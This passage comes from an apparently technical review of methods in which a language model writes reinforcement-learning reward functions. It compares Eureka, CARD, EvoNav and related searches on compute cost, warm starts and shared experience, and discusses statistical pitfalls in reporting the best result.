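| 8, ten times | +0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) | +0.05 (−0.04 to 0.12) |
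| 80, once | +0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) | +0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |
| 40, 20, 10, 5, 5 | +0.02 (0.00 to 0.03) | +0.06 (0.01 to 0.11) |
| 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 | +0.03 (0.01 to 0.05) | +0.10 (0.03 to 0.16) |

The third row is a tapered schedule, which starts with many candidates and narrows later, so that early rounds explore and later ones refine. The reverse schedule did just as well, scoring 0.01 higher in a direct comparison, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.03. Both beat five rounds of 16, but so did the other constant schedules. The most likely explanation is that the searches with 16 per round did slightly worse by chance.

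The second row is more surprising, because 80 first drafts with no feedback did as well as five rounds of 16 with Eureka's full report after each round. This doesn't fit well with Ma and colleagues' conclusion, but Claude Opus 5 writes better first drafts than GPT-4 did, and most of these tasks are much easier than Eureka's two-handed ones. The measure may also hide a real difference, because it takes the highest success that any of 80 policies reached at any checkpoint. With so many chances, a mediocre reward may have one excellent run.

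The development of ERA-U provides better evidence for depth, on the four tasks that the published methods hadn't mastered. One configuration with 24 trainings scored 0.13 above RDA (95% interval 0.02 to 0.23). Another put the same 24 trainings into only two rounds, of 16 and then eight, and scored 0.13 below RDA (−0.22 to −0.01). A configuration with a wide first round and a short tail scored 0.12 above RDA, so the width of the first round wasn't the problem. Each configuration had only three searches per task, and similar configurations later scored close to RDA, so cutting the rounds probably lowers the score by less than the 0.26 measured here.

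A search with about 20 training runs on a difficult task should therefore spread them over more than two rounds. With 80 runs on simple tasks and a strong model, the division into rounds can depend on what suits the available machines.

### CARD on a tenth of the budget

With only four trainings per search, CARD did worse in BIRD than the other methods, but by less than the researchers expected given how much less training it used. They take this as a sign that testing more candidates in each round has diminishing returns.

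Random sampling alone would also produce strongly diminishing returns. If the reward functions' scores are normally distributed, the best of four is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 40 is 2.16 above it, so ten times the training roughly doubles the advantage.

CARD returns the last reward it accepted instead of ranking its four rewards and choosing the best, so its results must come from good first drafts or useful revisions. It differs from Eureka in feedback and retries as well as budget.

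The CARD experiments cover only Meta-World and MuJoCo. A small budget does little harm on tasks that almost any sensible reward can solve, but four training runs might be far less adequate on HumanoidBench. Ten separate CARD searches would use about as much compute as one Eureka search. Comparing the best of those ten with Eureka's result would be a fairer test of how to spend the same budget.

### Shorter trainings

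The simplest way to reduce the compute an evaluation needs is to stop training early. In Gran Turismo, cutting each training run in the search from 1,500 epochs to 300 reduced the compute for 20 agents from 200 machine-days to 40. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues say the shorter runs had probably not converged but were usually long enough for the judge to tell the agents apart.

Short training runs can favour rewards that produce fast early progress over rewards that lead to better final policies. Suppose one reward gives a success rate of 60% after 300 epochs and 65% after 1,500, while another gives 50% and then 90%. A search that stops training at 300 epochs keeps the first reward, and the language model then revises it without any evidence that the second would have done better with longer training.

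A program can also set a separate stopping point for each training. During the development of ERA-U, some configurations stopped a training early based on the candidate's own reward. One such configuration used 10.7 million steps for its 24 trainings, against 24.8 million for the same configuration without early stopping. With early stopping, average success was 0.13 above RDA's, while the version with full trainings equalled RDA.

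That is a saving of 57% with no sign of harm, although the intervals overlap and each version had only three searches per task. The rule could still hurt results on tasks that the agent learns in sudden jumps. An arm that has learned to hover beside a cube may collect the same reward for a long time before it learns to grip, and the program might stop training just before then.

### Starting from a trained policy

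Eureka trains every policy from random weights, so each one must relearn how to stand up or reach for an object. A warm start instead copies the weights of the best policy so far and continues training them under the new reward.

ROSKA, one of the 14 methods that BIRD implements, uses a partial warm start. In its simplest form, such a blend is

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{best}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{random}}$$

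where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the policy's neural network. With $\alpha = 1$ the new policy starts as a copy of the old one, and with $\alpha = 0$ it starts from nothing. ROSKA chooses the ratio by Bayesian optimisation, using short test trainings. The random part matters because a policy that has settled into a habit, such as leaning on a box to push it, may explore too little to find anything better.

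BIRD's main comparison doesn't include ROSKA, so it gives no estimate of what the blend saves. The experiment on 30 design choices tested ordinary warm starts and found no clear improvement in the result. It kept the length of training fixed, so it didn't test whether warm starts would allow shorter training.

Warm starts also make it harder to tell which reward produced the final policy's performance. In BIRD, the methods RDA, ERA-U and ERA-S start each policy from the best one so far, so a policy from the fifth round can have five million steps of training behind it, while a Eureka policy never has more than one million. The final reward in a warm-started search may work only on policies that earlier rewards have partly trained. Training a policy from scratch with that reward would test this before the reward is reused.

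### Sharing experience between candidates

Another option is to train several agents, each with a different candidate reward, on the same simulated steps. A reward function is a program, so it can score any recorded step, including one that an agent took while learning from a different reward. If an arm moves 2 cm towards a cube, eight candidate rewards can each score that movement, and eight agents can learn from it, each using a different reward's score.

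LaRes gives each candidate reward its own agent, but all the agents share one store of experience, which LaRes relabels under every reward. It uses Thompson sampling to decide which agent collects the next batch of data. This method draws a random guess of each agent's quality from what is known so far and picks the agent with the highest guess, so promising agents act more often and uncertain ones still get a turn. From time to time, the language model rewrites the less successful rewards, and their agents restart as copies of the best agent.

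With eight agents, sharing could cut the simulated steps by up to seven eighths, but it doesn't cut the work of updating eight neural networks. The saving is therefore largest when simulation is slow, as on a games console, and may be small in a fast simulator on a graphics processor. The method also needs a learning algorithm that can use old data from other policies. PPO, the algorithm in Eureka, isn't designed to do this. BIRD implements LaRes but doesn't include it in the main comparison either.

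The main risk is that the shared data won't suit every reward. If the agent that collects most of the data tends to push a cube along the table, the data will contain few attempts at lifting it, so a good reward for lifting may look useless.

The Gran Turismo system uses a milder version of this idea. Every agent starts from random weights but can also learn from the stored experience of the previous round's best agent. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues tested this on five final rewards by training for the full 1,500 epochs with and without the extra data. The data often helped considerably in the early epochs, but the agents trained with and without it ended up behaving similarly. It is therefore useful mainly for the short trainings inside the search, and they used it there but not in the final trainings.

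### Giving more training to promising candidates

Eureka gives every candidate the same amount of training, even one that is clearly failing after the first tenth. Bandit algorithms address this waste. They are named after the problem of dividing a limited number of plays between slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. The player has to try each machine often enough to judge it without using too many plays on the bad ones.

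According to Cardenoso and Caarls, ORSO (2024) estimates the potential of each candidate reward function and selects the most promising for further work.

Suppose 16 candidates each train for 250,000 steps, and only the best four continue to one million. The first stage takes 4 million steps and the second takes 3 million, for a total of 7 million. Training all 16 candidates to one million would take 16 million. The 9 million steps saved could be used to test 20 more candidates in the same way.

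As with short trainings, a slow starter may drop out too soon. A bandit algorithm can reduce this risk by returning to candidates it has neglected, which the simple schedule above can't do. ORSO also needs a predefined measure of performance that is informative early in training. If no policy succeeds in the first 250,000 steps, success rate can't distinguish between the candidates. Cardenoso and Caarls didn't test ORSO, so their experiments don't show how it compares with equal training.

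### Cheap tests before full training

EvoNav, the system for robots in crowds, tests its rewards first on stored trajectories, then with small policies, and finally with full ones. The table gives the total training steps, calculated from Zhao and colleagues' settings, and the results in crowds with randomised pedestrians.

| Search includes | Candidates × rounds | Steps per training | Total steps added | Success | Collisions |
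|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward, no search | – | – | – | 89.4% | 7.9% |
| Ranking of stored trajectories | 8 × 10 | 0 | 0 | 90.1% | 7.6% |
| The same, plus small policies | 8 × 16 | 8,000 | 1 million | 92.9% | 5.9% |
| The same, plus full policies | 8 × 3 | 10 million | 240 million | 93.2% | 4.5% |

The small policies produced most of the gain in success with less than half a percent of the training steps. The full policies added only 0.3 percentage points of success, which is within the noise. They cut collisions by about 1.4 points, but timeouts rose from 1.4% to 2.3%, so the final robot may simply have been more cautious.

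Zhao and colleagues report that EvoNav used 9.2 hours of GPU time, compared with 36 for CARD. EvoNav used ten times as many language-model tokens, but these cost only $0.21. Its total cost was $4.81, 73% less than CARD's $18.02.

That comparison is difficult to interpret. EvoNav's published procedure still trains all eight candidates in full in each of three rounds, or 24 full trainings. If these fit into 9.2 hours, each took at most 23 minutes on average, and 36 hours would be enough for more than 90, but CARD was designed to train only a handful. Either Zhao and colleagues ran CARD in a way that took unusually long, or the two figures measure different things.

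The larger uncertainty is whether the low-compute tests pick the right rewards. A good proxy must rank candidates in roughly the same order as full training would. Zhao and colleagues propose checking this with rank correlations between the stages, but the evidence they present is that the scores have a similar distribution in each stage, especially the last two.

Similar score distributions don't establish that the rewards rank in a similar order. Three rewards could score 80%, 85% and 90% with small policies and 90%, 85% and 80% with full ones. The distributions would be identical, but the reward that scored highest on the proxy would be the worst with full policies. A direct check would be to put about 20 unchanged rewards through both kinds of training and compare the rankings.

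### Asking the model for a simpler function

Every method so far reduces the compute needed to test a candidate. ProgressCounts (2024) instead gives the language model an easier function to write, which could reduce the number of candidates needed. The model writes a progress function, which estimates how far the agent has advanced towards its goal. For opening a drawer, it might return the distance from the gripper to the handle and how far the drawer has moved. The model doesn't have to choose the weights and thresholds of a complete reward, which are easy to get wrong.

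In exchange, a person describes the task and supplies a small library of helper functions for the model. This is extra work for each new kind of task, although similar tasks can share a library. A measure of progress may also leave out how the robot should move. Cardenoso and Caarls describe ProgressCounts in their review of earlier methods but don't include it in their experiments, so they give no measured saving to compare with the work of writing the helpers.

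### How much of a winner's score is luck

When each evaluation takes less compute, a search can test more candidates, which makes it more likely that one will score high by chance. In the simplest case, every candidate in a batch is equally good. Suppose policies trained with each reward succeed 60% of the time on average, and the success rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.10. The table shows how far above 0.60 the best score would be if this variation is normally distributed.

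| Trainings | Average luck of the best | Apparent success |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| 40 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| 80 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| 400 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

A search that found nothing could therefore report an improvement from 60% to 78% after a single round of 16.

Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Suppose true success rates also vary between rewards with a standard deviation of 0.10. The best of 16 then appears to be 0.25 above average, but on average only half of that lead remains when a new policy is trained with the same reward.

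Training each candidate twice would make the scores more reliable but halve the number of candidates. In this example, the best of eight rewards trained twice each appears to be 0.17 above average and is actually 0.116 above. The best of 16 rewards trained once each is actually 0.125 above average. Training once finds a slightly better reward, but the score overstates that reward's quality much more.

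It is therefore reasonable for Eureka to train each candidate once when choosing a parent, but the scores from those single runs are unsuitable for reporting how good the final reward is.

### Best and average over ten searches

Results also vary by chance when a team repeats the whole search. For LEARN-Opt, the table gives each average with the standard deviation across the ten searches, and each best result with the standard deviation across the four new seeds for the best reward.

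| Measure | Average search | Variation between searches | Best search | Variation between its seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, squared angle × 1,000 (lower is better) | 5.59 | 1.2 | 3.40 | 0.57 |
| Quadcopter, distance from goal (lower is better) | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Ant, forward speed | 5.30 | 2.50 | 8.07 | 0.42 |
| Humanoid, forward speed | 4.46 | 0.52 | 5.42 | 0.23 |
| Drawer, share of steps open | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.35 |

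Across the five tasks, the best search is about 1.5 standard deviations better than the average one. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best results are about as good as we would expect from ordinary variation between searches.

On the ant, the differences between the ten rewards are mostly real. Averaging over four seeds halves the noise from 0.42 to about 0.21, which is small compared with the variation of 2.50 between searches. Running more searches and keeping the best is therefore worthwhile on this task.

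For the drawer, however, averaging over four seeds leaves noise of about 0.18, as large as the whole variation between searches. With that much noise, the best of ten equally good rewards would score about 0.42. The observed 0.52 is not much higher, so much of the best drawer reward's lead may come from luck in its four seeds. This estimate is rough, because rewards that never open the drawer will vary less than the best one.

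Cardenoso and Caarls chose the best reward by its average over the four new seeds and then reported that same average. The search had not used these seeds, but using them to choose the reward still biased the reported average. Testing the chosen reward on four more seeds would have removed this bias.

Repeated searches can take a great deal of compute. Ten Eureka searches in this experiment needed 400 trainings per task, as many as Eureka's original five larger searches. If three in ten Gran Turismo searches produce an agent that beats GT Sophy, as in the experiment, a team would need seven searches for a 90% chance of at least one. Those seven would take 350 machine-days, at 40 for each search and ten for each final training. Because three in ten is an imprecise estimate, the number of searches needed could plausibly be anywhere from three to more than 30.

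### How to retest a result

In a fair retest, researchers fix the final reward and use it to train several policies from random weights, with seeds the search did not use. They report the average and the spread. They train the same number of policies with the reference reward and choose checkpoints by the same rule. If they pick the best of several searches, they should choose it with one set of seeds and report the result from another.

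Running new seeds only tests that particular reward. Anyone claiming that one search method beats another also has to repeat the search, because the language model may write better or worse rewards each time. BIRD repeats its searches, while Li and colleagues ran each search only once.

The number of trainings should depend on the size of the difference that matters. With a standard deviation of 0.10, five trainings of each of two rewards give a 95% interval of about ±0.12 for the difference between them. That is enough to confirm an improvement from 60% to 80%, but not one from 60% to 65%. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 takes about 31 trainings of each reward.

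Training the final reward and the reference reward five times each adds ten runs to the 40 in a BIRD search, an increase of 25%. If the budget is fixed, running four rounds instead of five would make room for almost all of them.
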